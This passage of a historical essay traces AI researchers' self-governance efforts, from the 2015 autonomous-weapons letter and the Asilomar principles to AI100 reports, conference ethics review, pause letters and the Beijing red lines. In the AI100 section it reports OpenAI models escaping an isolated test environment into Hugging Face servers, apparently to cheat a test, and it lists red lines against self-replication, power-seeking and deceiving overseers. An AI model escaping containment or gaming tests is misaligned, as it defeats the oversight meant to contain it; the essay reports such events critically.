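Selman's guess that researchers could agree about weapons proved right within seven months. At the IJCAI conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015, Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, presented another open letter from the institute. It called for a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control. By the end of the year, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed it, including Horvitz, Norvig, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook and six past presidents of AAAI. Over 17,000 other people had also signed.

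The letter was a change from the earlier meetings, since Baltimore had ruled weapons out of the discussion in 1975 and the 2009 panel had proposed no limit on them. It also had a specific aim, unlike a general appeal for beneficial AI. However, it asked governments to act, and most signatories did not build weapons, so they gave up little by signing. Russell and colleagues had listed as hard questions whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough for such a ban and whether anyone could enforce it. "Offensive" is no easier to define, since the same armed drone can guard a base or attack one.

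### How the institute arrived at 23 principles

The institute's next conference took place at Asilomar from 5 to 8 January 2017, straight after a workshop for the grant winners. The organisers' page lists more than 150 people, including Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google; Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei of OpenAI (Amodei now heads Anthropic); the director of the American Civil Liberties Union; and a campaigner from Human Rights Watch. Musk was a speaker and a sponsor.

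The organisers wanted to find out whether AI researchers had a shared vision for their field. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they went about it:

1. They read existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and made a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology.
2. They looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a set of draft principles.
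3. Before the conference, they surveyed the people who were coming, asked for improvements and additions, and revised the draft heavily.
4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles. The groups added several new ones and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one.
5. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version, and kept a principle only if at least 90% supported it.

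Gizmodo also reported the 90% figure at the time. Five of the 23 surviving principles concern research, thirteen concern ethics and values, and five concern longer-term issues.

The 2017 procedure was in some ways better than the one in 1975, when the organisers wrote the statement overnight and participants voted by a public show of hands. In 2017 the attendees saw the principles in advance and answered a survey, which puts less pressure on dissenters than a public vote. Participants had a smaller role at a 2026 Asilomar conference on AI in nuclear and biological security, where the secretariat adopted a set of principles in its own name after more than 100 experts had discussed the subject (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*).

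But a 90% threshold favours statements that few people object to. If 150 people voted, 16 objections were enough to remove a principle. A proposal to forbid some kind of research, or to let inspectors into laboratories, would have needed support from nearly every executive and researcher it affected. The institute's account doesn't include the vote on each principle or the principles that failed, so we can't tell where the main disagreements were.

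Slate Star Codex called most of the principles "generic platitudes". At some tables people rolled their eyes at the exercise, and at others they argued fiercely. Dan Weld, who had co-written the 1994 paper on safe software agents, signed the principles and agreed with Principle 19, which warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, but said it bothered him. He thought it implied that superhuman AI might come very soon, and that this implication distracted people from job losses and terrorism.

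### What two of the principles would require

Principle 5, on race avoidance, reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It addresses competitive pressure, which attendees discussed at Asilomar. If two companies are about to finish equally powerful systems and only one stops to test, the other releases first and may gain a lasting advantage.

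To follow the principle, the head of a company would have to agree with rivals on which tests they would all complete, and then delay any product that had not passed. An engineer could only urge their employer to do this, and a professor who wasn't building anything competitive would have almost nothing to do.

Any company could claim to be complying, because AI had no formal safety standards in 2017 and nobody had agreed what counted as cutting corners. To check, an outsider would need to know which tests a company had planned, which it had dropped and why, and the principles gave nobody a right to this information. The attendees also knew that the race might be international. Most were American or European, and they realised that they had few contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia.

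Principle 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) covers systems designed to repeatedly improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. This is essentially Good's intelligence explosion. The principle does not forbid such systems but requires them to be "subject to strict safety and control measures". It does not specify who must apply these measures.

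A signatory would have to decide whether Principle 22 applied and what "strict" meant. A company that used its AI to help write the next version could say that it had designed a programming assistant, not a self-improving system. The principle also gives no levels or examples of strict measures, whereas the biologists' 1975 statement specified airlocks, showers and weakened bacteria for its highest level of containment.

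This was partly because nobody knew what to write. Ideally, a system would prove that its successor was safe before switching it on. But if the successor reasons in the same way, the system has to prove that its own kind of reasoning is reliable. Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out the obvious way of doing this for any consistent system powerful enough to do ordinary arithmetic. Russell and colleagues wrote that it was not yet clear whether or how researchers could get around the problem.

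Inspectors could still check simpler precautions, such as whether a person approves each change or whether the system can reach the internet. But they would need the company's permission, and the principles do not require the company to give it.

### The critics and the organisers' reply

Andrew Maynard, who studies risk at Arizona State University, attended the conference and soon afterwards criticised its results in the Guardian. *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI* (Stilgoe and Maynard, 2017) called the principles "good stuff" but "all rather Motherhood and Apple Pie", meaning that hardly anyone could oppose them. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who was also at Asilomar, told Gizmodo that people had talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but very little about what those values were. Gizmodo also noted that the principles had no provision for enforcement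 or updating, and that developers could violate them without consequences.

Blue and Hogan (2024) criticize the principles more broadly in *Getting democracy wrong*. They find the wording loose in places. Principle 1, for example, contrasts "undirected" with "beneficial" intelligence, although something can do good or harm whether or not it is directed. Principle 12 gives people rights over the data they generate, but does not mention data that others collect about them.

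Their main objection is to who took part. The institute invited all the attendees, the public could not influence the agenda, and many of those present had a financial interest in AI. Blue and Hogan quote Paul Berg, who led the 1975 meeting and warned in 2008 that once company scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for researchers to agree with the public on how to regulate it. By this standard, it was already too late for AI before the conference started, because company researchers were among the field's leaders and had helped to plan the San Juan meeting.

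Blue and Hogan overstate some of their case, including the attendance, which they put at over 1,000. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, appears in the organisers' photograph of the meeting, but they list her as absent. Kate Crawford, another critic, spoke on a panel about law. Only five of the principles deal with longer-term issues, and others cover privacy, courts and the sharing of wealth, so the meeting was less focused on existential risk at the expense of present harms than they suggest. They correctly note that several leading researchers on bias in AI were missing, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble.

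The Slate Star Codex blogger, who sympathised with the organisers, partly supports the claim that they were promoting an agenda. In his account, they surrounded an afternoon on superintelligence with respectable subjects such as biased algorithms and unemployment, so that sceptics could attend without embarrassment. Prominent speakers then called for an end to the taboo on safety research, and the audience applauded. He thought this made everyone believe that everyone agreed, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". He considered this a success because he thought the research was valuable.

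In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers hoped the principles would provide material for "vigorous discussion" and "aspirational goals". Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the institute's founders, told Gizmodo that vagueness was a strength at such an early stage, because developers would at least start to think about the effects of their tools. He wanted the process to involve a very diverse group of people but also to be based on the knowledge of those who understood the systems. The institute invited public comments on the principles after the conference, and that November it let its critics present their views in its podcast *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017).

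This answers the complaint about wording better than the complaint about participation. A first draft can reasonably be vague, but the public could comment only after the invited group had agreed on the text, and the 23 principles have not changed since.

Lin defended unenforced norms with the example of landmines. He said the United States had not signed the treaty banning anti-personnel mines but mostly abided by it, because breaking such a strong norm would have serious consequences. The example looks less reassuring now, since the United States supplied anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024. It also made the AI principles look stronger than they were, because it is easier to see whether an army has laid mines than whether someone has followed the principles.

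### What the signatories did later

The principles have 5,720 signatures, including 1,797 from AI and robotics researchers, according to the California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a resolution that recites all 23 principles. An analysis by the California State Assembly notes that they are not legally binding. The conduct of the few signatories and attendees who run AI companies is a better test of the principles than the number of signatures.

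Musk endorsed the principles in 2017. In March 2023 he signed the institute's open letter asking for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI systems, and by July he had launched an AI company, xAI, as Fortune (2023) reported. He said he wanted it to help prevent human extinction. Another well-funded team makes a race harder to avoid, but starting one does not in itself break Principle 5, which is about safety standards and not the number of teams. The principle is also worded so loosely that Musk could say he was keeping it.

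Altman and Hassabis both took part in the Asilomar conference. Altman criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune (2023). Two months after the letter, he and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Altman had a point about the letter, but the statement was even less specific and did not commit his company to anything.

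Google's treatment of its own critics tests Principle 4, which calls for a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency. Blue and Hogan cite Google's firing of Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its research on AI ethics, as evidence that good principles do not change how companies behave. Google said that Gebru had resigned, which she denied. No one was responsible for deciding whether the company had broken the principle.

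Under Principle 18, countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. In September 2026, more than eleven years after the Buenos Aires letter, the Future of Life Institute reported that ministers and UN officials were still urging states to start negotiating a treaty. By then the institute's president, Tegmark, had stopped relying on voluntary restraint. When the US Department of War issued an ultimatum that February, he called on lawmakers to put limits on AI into law, so that safety and basic rights would not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy".

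## Standing studies, codes and ethics review, 2014–2026

The meetings of 2015 and 2017 depended on one nonprofit, which raised the money and invited the participants. Eric Horvitz wanted an arrangement that would outlast its organisers. His 2009 panel had met once and never published its final report, so in 2014 he persuaded Stanford University to host the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The study is meant to reassess the field every five years for at least a century. Over the same period, learned societies and conferences wrote rules about the potential harms of AI research.

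### How a hundred-year study works

Horvitz thought a university would be the most stable host for such a long project. The study has an endowment, so it doesn't have to raise money for each report. A standing committee with rotating membership runs it. Every five years the committee decides what the next report should cover and recruits a study panel, which works for about a year and publishes its assessment. The committee can also call special studies between these reports. According to AI100, the committee's current chair is Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto.

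In the memo that set out the plan, Horvitz listed 18 possible topics, including privacy, warfare, neuroscience and loss of control. On loss of control, he asked whether the feared outcomes were possible, how they might come about and what research would make them less likely. He wrote that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". A study could address them by showing that an outcome was infeasible or by advising people how to prevent it. This brief was more open than the 2009 panel's advice to reassure the public, although Horvitz also worried that premature anxiety might slow or stop valuable research.

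Since 2021 the panels have answered 12 standing questions, including what the most pressing dangers of AI are. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, who then chaired the committee, told Brown University (2021) that he expected later panels to answer the same questions every five years. Fixed questions make it harder for a panel to drop an awkward subject, and they let readers check old answers against later events. The 2016 panel had no such list, so readers can compare only the last two reports question by question.

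| Report | Panel | Scope | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 17 members, chaired by Peter Stone | Eight areas of life in a North American city up to 2030 | "No cause for concern" about an imminent threat |
| 2021 | 17 members, chaired by Michael Littman of Brown University | The standing questions | Little attention; the main dangers came from how people used AI |
| 2026 | 12 members, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford | The standing questions and two deep dives | Risks once seen as science fiction are emerging |

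The Computing Research Association, which represents American computer science departments, praised AI100 as unique partly because its authors worked in the field and had an "insider's" perspective (CRA, *Second Report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Insiders know what current systems can do, but they also tend to share assumptions about what comes next.

### The confident report of 2016

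Three members of the first panel (Oren Etzioni, David Parkes and Milind Tambe) had served on the 2009 panel, as had two members of the standing committee, Horvitz and Tom Mitchell.

The committee, whose first chair was the Harvard computer scientist Grosz, had expected to spend several years planning, but AI was entering daily life too quickly for that (Grosz and Stone 2018, *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*). The panel brainstormed online and drafted its sections during one full day of writing at AAAI's conference in February 2016. Grosz and Stone acknowledged that the rush left the panel less diverse in geography and discipline than they had wanted.

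AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) covers transport, home robots, healthcare, education, poor communities, public safety, work and entertainment. The committee limited the study to a typical North American city, which put military uses outside its scope. The report calls for more research on fairness, privacy and the social effects of AI, and for more technical expertise in government. It also warns that poorly informed regulation could be "a tragic mistake".

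On loss of control, the panel wrote that nobody had developed machines with long-term goals of their own, or was likely to in the near future. This was a reasonable judgement about 2016. The panel went further, writing that a race of superhuman robots was not "on the horizon or probably even possible". Speakers from the 2009 panel had reported unanimous agreement that human-level AI was possible in principle, and the 2016 panel did not explain why machines could not surpass that level.

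Grosz and Stone concluded in 2018 that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction", and they argued against expecting it soon. Each application, they wrote, took years of focused research and careful construction. For example, driving a car and folding laundry require different algorithms, so success at one is little evidence that the same technology could do the other.

The argument described the AI of the time well, but it wrongly predicted that each new ability would generally have to be built separately. Although laundry remained hard for AI, researchers then found that one large neural network, trained mainly to predict text, could translate, summarise, write programs and answer questions.

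The way the panel treated other opinions probably made it overconfident. Grosz and Stone wrote that the panel deliberately gave little weight to positions it considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic, because it wanted a balanced and sober assessment. Leaving out the extremes makes a report look balanced, but it also assumes in advance how large the risk is.

The report reached governments. It helped shape a series of workshops sponsored by the White House science office, and Finland's prime minister invited Stone to speak at the announcement of the country's national AI strategy in February 2017.

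### Misuse in 2021, escapes in 2026

The second panel was more international. Sonenberg, a committee member, and Walsh, a panel member, noted (2021) that it included people from law, political science, sociology and economics. Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics scholar on the panel, told ActuIA that the key change since 2016 was "a much greater concern about the potential risks and challenges of AI".

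Most of this concern was about how people use AI, and losing control of it was a minor theme. The panel answered the question on pressing dangers by discussing disinformation, discrimination in medicine, the use of statistics to make decisions about justice, and "techno-solutionism", the belief that AI can fix any problem. Stanford HAI's summary, *The latest chapter in a 100-year study*, stressed everyday applications and how people were abusing them.

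The report came out in September 2021, 14 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The next panel admitted that its predecessors had not foreseen ChatGPT. OpenAI had already published the large language model GPT-3 in 2020, so this was an awkward failure for the earlier panel, whose main qualification was inside knowledge. When Wooldridge presented the third report at Stanford in November 2026, he discussed, among other topics, why insiders had underestimated how far they could get by scaling up (Stanford HAI, *AI Goes Mainstream*, 2026). Scaling means training AI systems with ever more data and computing power.

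That third report appeared on 10 November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists its 12 main conclusions. One is that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", while older ethical concerns need ever more attention. Others are that AI has become a transformative force in active wars and that cybersecurity is a major area of risk.

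The panel based this on particular incidents. According to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the panel cites OpenAI's confirmation in July that two of its models had left their isolated test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models had not been told to do this and were apparently looking for a way to cheat on the test. The panel also cites Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from public release because the model had found security flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

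In the OpenAI case, the company was testing how well the models could hack and had removed their usual safeguards, so ordinary users would not have met them in this form. The models were far from unstoppable, but they did cross a barrier that their developers had built to contain them. They caused trouble while pursuing a goal that the test had given them, whereas the 2016 panel had been discussing machines with goals of their own when it judged the danger too remote to worry about.

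The 2009 panel's warning about crime has proved more accurate than its reassurance about control. The 2026 panel cites FBI figures of nearly $21 billion in American losses from online crime in 2025, up 26% from 2024, and attributes much of the increase to AI.

Five years is a long time between reports in such a fast-moving field. "This report will be out of date by the time you read it," the panel wrote, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*. AI100 has tried to fill the gaps with the AI Index, which it started after the first report and which publishes statistics on the field every year. In *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), Horvitz, Stone, McIlraith and Vincent Conitzer wrote that the next several decades might be a turning point comparable to the industrial revolution, and that AI's short-term and long-term effects were both critically important. This was a big change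 for Stone, who had joined Grosz six years earlier in calling general-purpose AI science fiction.

The 2026 panel also complained that AI was affecting billions of people who had had little say in how companies developed it. It cited a Pew survey in which 56% of experts, but only 17% of the American public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. AI100 also gives the public little say, because its committee chooses the experts who write its reports.

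### AAAI polls the field

AAAI appointed another presidential panel under Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher who had helped to organise the 2015 San Juan conference. Unlike the 2009 panel, its 24 researchers produced a full report, which they published in March 2025, on the future of AI research. The report's 17 chapters include one on ethics and safety and another on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. The panel also ran a survey, which 475 people answered.

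On AGI the results were:

- 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it.
- 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly.
- 82% thought that AGI should be publicly owned even if private companies developed it.
- 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety and control mechanisms existed.

A large majority of respondents favoured taking the industry's most valuable product into public ownership, a far more drastic form of regulation than most governments have considered, yet rejected a pause. Perhaps many wanted to continue their research and distrusted the companies that would profit from it. It is also easier for a university researcher to say that somebody else should give up ownership than to agree to stop work.

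Of the respondents who answered the ethics questions, 75% named misinformation among the most pressing challenges, 59% named privacy and 49% named responsibility for what AI systems do. Respondents could choose their topics, and only about a third answered these questions.

If the 475 had been a random sample of AI researchers, the margin of error would have been about four percentage points. But the respondents volunteered, which can distort a result much more than that. Suppose 1,000 researchers doubt scaling and 1,000 believe in it. If 30% of the doubters reply and only 10% of the believers do, the survey receives 300 answers from doubters and 100 from believers, so the share of doubters appears to be 75% instead of 50%.

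There was some reason to expect this distortion, because about two-thirds of the respondents worked in universities, while companies built the largest models and employed many of the people with most faith in scaling. The survey is therefore better evidence of what AAAI's own community thought than of opinion in the whole field. Doubt about scaling is also a poor reason to expect slow progress. The 2026 AI100 panel agreed that scaling was running short of good data and affordable computing power, but it expected reasoning methods and better algorithms to take over, and thought the next five years could be as surprising as the last five.

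Despite these faults, AAAI's method was an improvement because it let readers see minority views. Anyone could read in 2025 that 30% of respondents had not opposed a halt, whereas in 2009 a phrase about "overall" scepticism had hidden David McAllester's dissent.

### How likely do researchers think a catastrophe is?

AI Impacts, the research group led by Katja Grace, has several times asked its respondents for a probability of disaster, which AAAI did not do. In late 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It asked one group for the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. Another group answered a version of the question about people being unable to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence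 Research Institute cited the higher figure in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) as the typical view of researchers.

The gap between the two answers shows how rough these numbers are, because losing control of AI is only one way AI might cause such a disaster and can't be more likely than all the ways together. The more specific question probably made the danger easier to imagine. Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and they were experts on building AI, with no record of accurate forecasts about society. The survey does establish that some people in the field were by then worried about extinction, whereas the 2009 panel had thought that only outsiders were. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad.

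*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a newer survey, which asked about nearer and less extreme harms. In late 2025, 272 AI experts from many countries rated 24 risks in a three-round Delphi study, the same method of repeated polling that Firschein and colleagues had used in 1973. The experts judged that, if people carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. They expected the most severe harms to come from dangerous capabilities, competition, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information.

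These figures depend on a broad definition of catastrophe, which includes more than a million deaths but also more than $100 billion in financial losses. At the 2025 rate, American losses from online crime would pass that amount in five years, and would count as a catastrophe if they were added together and attributed to AI. The risks also overlap, since a single cyberattack could involve dangerous capabilities, competition and weapons at once. Treating them as eighteen independent risks of 10% each would ignore this overlap and give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85). The study is more useful for ranking risks than for estimating the total risk.

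### ACM's code and its limits

Anyone could ignore the studies' advice, but ACM's code of ethics applies to all its members. Under the 2018 version, the first major revision since 1992, members must avoid harm and evaluate the risks of the systems they work on. The code calls for "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers must reassess them frequently as people use it, or not deploy it.

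Read literally, this is one of the strictest rules any computing society has written. Nobody could reliably predict what people would do with ChatGPT, so the rule would have required any member who helped release it to make sure OpenAI kept testing it afterwards. The code also tells members to report signs of danger to their managers and, if the managers do nothing, to consider blowing the whistle. It adds that reckless reports can themselves do harm.

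ACM's penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and they apply to individuals. Companies are not members, so they break no ACM rule by releasing a risky system. An engineer who objects to a release could lose their job, while one who goes along with it faces at worst a complaint to a committee. ACM seems never to have publicly punished anyone for deploying a dangerous AI system, but its proceedings are confidential, so there may be cases it has not announced.

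### Making authors write about harm

In March 2018 Brent Hecht of Northwestern University and other younger computer scientists wrote for ACM's Future of Computing Academy that computing papers routinely advertised their benefits to society and hardly ever mentioned the harm they might do. They wanted peer reviewers to insist that papers discuss both. The field had more leverage in peer review because reviewers decide which papers appear.

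Under the proposal, researchers who claimed in a paper that their office automation software would save companies money would also have to consider the people who might lose their jobs, drawing on existing research, and discuss policies or further technology that might reduce the harm. Hecht wanted reviewers to reject a paper or send it back if it failed to disclose its likely effects, but not because those effects were bad. Reviewers would therefore not be banning research, which made the proposal much easier to accept than Weizenbaum's demand in 1976 that researchers leave some work alone.

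NeurIPS adopted a version of the idea in 2020, requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact that covered ethical aspects and future consequences for society, good and bad. Authors who thought the requirement did not apply to them, such as those proving a theorem, could say so. The conference also appointed ethics reviewers and reserved the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds.

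In February 2020, shortly before the rule came in, the prominent researcher Joseph Redmon announced that he had stopped working on computer vision because of its military uses and the threat to privacy. Redmon had created YOLO, a widely used program for recognising objects in images. Other researchers published the next version of YOLO that April.

Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos analysed 300 of the statements. Authors wrote about bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but varied greatly in how specific they were. Some described a chain of events by which their method might hurt a particular group, while others discussed only technical benefits such as faster computation. Authors often left unclear who should prevent the harm they described.

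Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the papers accepted that year and compared them by subject, country and type of employer. They found that authors were more willing to discuss benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues blamed this partly on incentives, since an author who candidly described a serious danger might give a reviewer a reason to object, while a bland paragraph carried no risk. They also thought the conference had given too little guidance and that authors needed more open discussion of what a good statement looked like.

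In 2021, after one year, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that mixed questions about possible harm with questions about whether a paper's results could be reproduced. Authors could now discuss social effects wherever they fitted in the paper. The checklist is quicker to complete and reminds authors of specific duties, such as checking that they have permission to use a dataset. But it gives them less reason to think about what might go wrong, because they can answer "not applicable" in a second, while writing even a poor paragraph takes a few minutes of thought.

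### How a flagged paper moves through review

Suppose a team submits a paper on recognising people by the way they walk, trained on videos of pedestrians in a city centre.

1. The authors complete the checklist. They state whether their work follows the NeurIPS code of ethics, whether they have discussed negative effects, and what safeguards they will add if they release a model that others could misuse.
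2. A technical reviewer notices that the paper doesn't mention the pedestrians' consent, ticks a box for ethical concerns and explains the problem.
3. Ethics reviewers, who belong to a separate pool, read the paper for that issue. They don't judge whether the method works.
4. The authors see the comments and reply. They might show that a university board approved the recording, or offer to withhold the videos.
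5. The ethics reviewers advise the conference's organisers, who decide whether to accept the paper, require changes or, rarely, reject it.

This procedure deals well with consent, privacy and the treatment of people who label data, because someone can check the facts and the authors can usually fix the problem. It works much less well when the problem is the purpose of the research. Police and authoritarian governments could use gait recognition to follow people who cover their faces, and no change to the paper would prevent that. The procedure also depends on a technical reviewer to notice the problem, and that reviewer may have several other papers to read.

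NeurIPS kept this advisory review in 2026, along with its ban on research meant to make weapons deadlier. ICML has required an impact statement in every paper since 2024. Its instructions include a ready-made sentence for authors who think no consequences of their work need highlighting, and many papers use it word for word. AAAI asks for less, although it commissioned both presidential panels. Ethics statements are optional at its conference, and its code of conduct is largely adapted from ACM's.

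### Stanford holds back the grant

Conferences review papers after researchers have spent the money and finished the work, so Stanford tried moving the review to the start of a project. Universities already have boards that protect people who take part in experiments, but under American federal rules those boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A project on gait recognition could therefore satisfy the board by treating its volunteers properly, regardless of how governments later used the method.

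Michael Bernstein, a Stanford computer scientist, and colleagues designed the Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap. *Ethics and society review*, published in 2021, describes the review's first year with a large AI grant programme at the university. Applicants wrote a short statement about the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. The grant programme first chose proposals on their merits. A panel of professors from fields including philosophy, medicine, political science and computer science then read the statements and, where necessary, worked with the researchers to improve them. The programme released funding only after the panel had finished.

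The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year. It most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, misuse, and datasets that represented some groups badly. Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the researchers. All 26 who responded were willing to go through the process again, and 15 of them (58%) felt it had influenced the design of their project.

These are probably the best figures available on whether ethics review changes AI research, but they come from a small survey run by the people who designed the scheme. The 95% confidence interval for the 58% runs from 37% to 77%. The researchers were describing their own behaviour, and there was no comparison group of projects that skipped the review. Their willingness to continue may also reflect that the process was light and that a grant followed. Still, more than half of the respondents said they had changed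 something while it was easy to do so, and no comparable result exists for conference checklists.

### Does review at publication come too late?

GPT-3 is an example of the problem. OpenAI's paper on it included a long and thoughtful discussion of misuse, bias and energy consumption, and won an award at NeurIPS in 2020. But OpenAI had posted the paper online in May and begun offering access to the model in June, months before the conference accepted the paper. Ethics reviewers could have asked for changes to the discussion, but they had no way to stop the release.

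Later models did not go through even this review. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it published its own technical report, so it did not need a conference's approval. OpenAI left the model's size, training data and training method out of the report, citing competition and safety. Review at publication therefore puts more pressure on students and university researchers than on the companies building the most powerful systems.

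Supporters can reply that review is meant to change researchers' habits more than their papers. Many of the engineers who build commercial models learned their trade by publishing at NeurIPS and ICML. If they have had to consider misuse in every paper since they were students, they may raise it in company jobs, where no outside reviewer sees what they do. Researchers who expect questions about consent or safeguards can also collect their data differently from the start. The 1975 Asilomar meeting of biologists offers some support for this, since Berg and Church both thought that learning to handle microbes safely was among its most lasting benefits.

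This is plausible for data collection, where the rules are specific and a bad choice can keep a paper from being published. It is less convincing for loss of control or a race between companies. Biologists who stopped pipetting by mouth had learned a precaution that worked in any laboratory, but an author who pastes in ICML's standard sentence has learned only how to satisfy the requirement. Bernstein's survey suggests that a conversation with critics before funding is released does more than a form filled in at the end of a project. Companies could arrange similar conversations before they train a model, but they would choose the reviewers and could overrule them.

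## Public statements, scientists' dialogues and calls to slow down, 2023–2026

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute appealed to AI companies in an open letter that anyone could sign. The institute had earlier organised the 2015 and 2017 conferences, which were by invitation only.

### From a six-month pause to a ban

The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public, verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of modern neural networks, signed early, as did Stuart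 Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. The letter's demand was clear enough that anyone could see the companies had not met it, whereas it is harder to tell whether they have followed the 2017 Asilomar principles. But a pause would have affected the companies unevenly, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 and would have had to stop there while its rivals were free to catch up. The letter also gave no way to measure a model's power, and a laboratory can't be sure how capable a model will be before training it.

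In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, gave another reason for rejecting the idea. He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. In his view, the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them to prevent dangerous behaviour would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but the letter had proposed using the six months to agree on safety rules and a system of audits, both of which Amodei was still asking for in 2026.

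In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a statement that was much easier to sign. Its single 22-word sentence called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first, including Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers.

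The sentence didn't commit anyone to act, but it made the subject more respectable. In 2009 AAAI's panel had treated the fear of losing control as coming from outside the field. Now some of the field's most cited researchers and its leading executives had endorsed a stronger version of it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence to the European Parliament that September.

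In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went much further. It called for a ban on developing AI that would significantly outperform people at essentially all intellectual tasks, until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Bengio, Hinton and Wozniak signed, along with Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama. The number of signatories soon passed 100,000. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

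The institute did not say who would decide whether the two conditions had been met. Surveys like those by AAAI and AI Impacts could measure scientific opinion, but someone would have to choose which scientists to ask and how large a majority would count as a consensus.

No country adopted the ban. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar later proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Their bill is stricter than the statement, which left a way to lift the ban.

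### Chinese and Western scientists draw red lines

The people who met at Asilomar in 2017 had few contacts in China. The International Dialogues on AI Safety were an attempt to fix this. Bengio, Russell and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, brought together small groups of senior scientists, first at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023 and later in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

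In Beijing, in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross. A system should not:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- help people design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm;
- mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or tendency to do any of these things.

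These lines are more useful than Principle 22 of 2017, which required "strict" measures for self-improving systems but did not describe them. An investigator could check whether a real event crossed a line. For example, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 did little economic damage, so on a literal reading it fell just short of the line on cyberattacks.

The rule on self-improvement has a bigger gap, because it lets AI improve itself as long as people approve and assist, even if they barely understand what they are approving. The rule would thus allow Anthropic's current practice, in which its AI, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

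The scientists could not bind any company or government, although some of the Chinese participants advised their government. Their later meetings focused more on enforcement. In Venice in September 2024, they proposed international arrangements for emergencies and joint research on how countries could verify each other's safety claims. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to require safety assurances from developers before deployment.

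### A research agenda, an association and a conference in Berkeley

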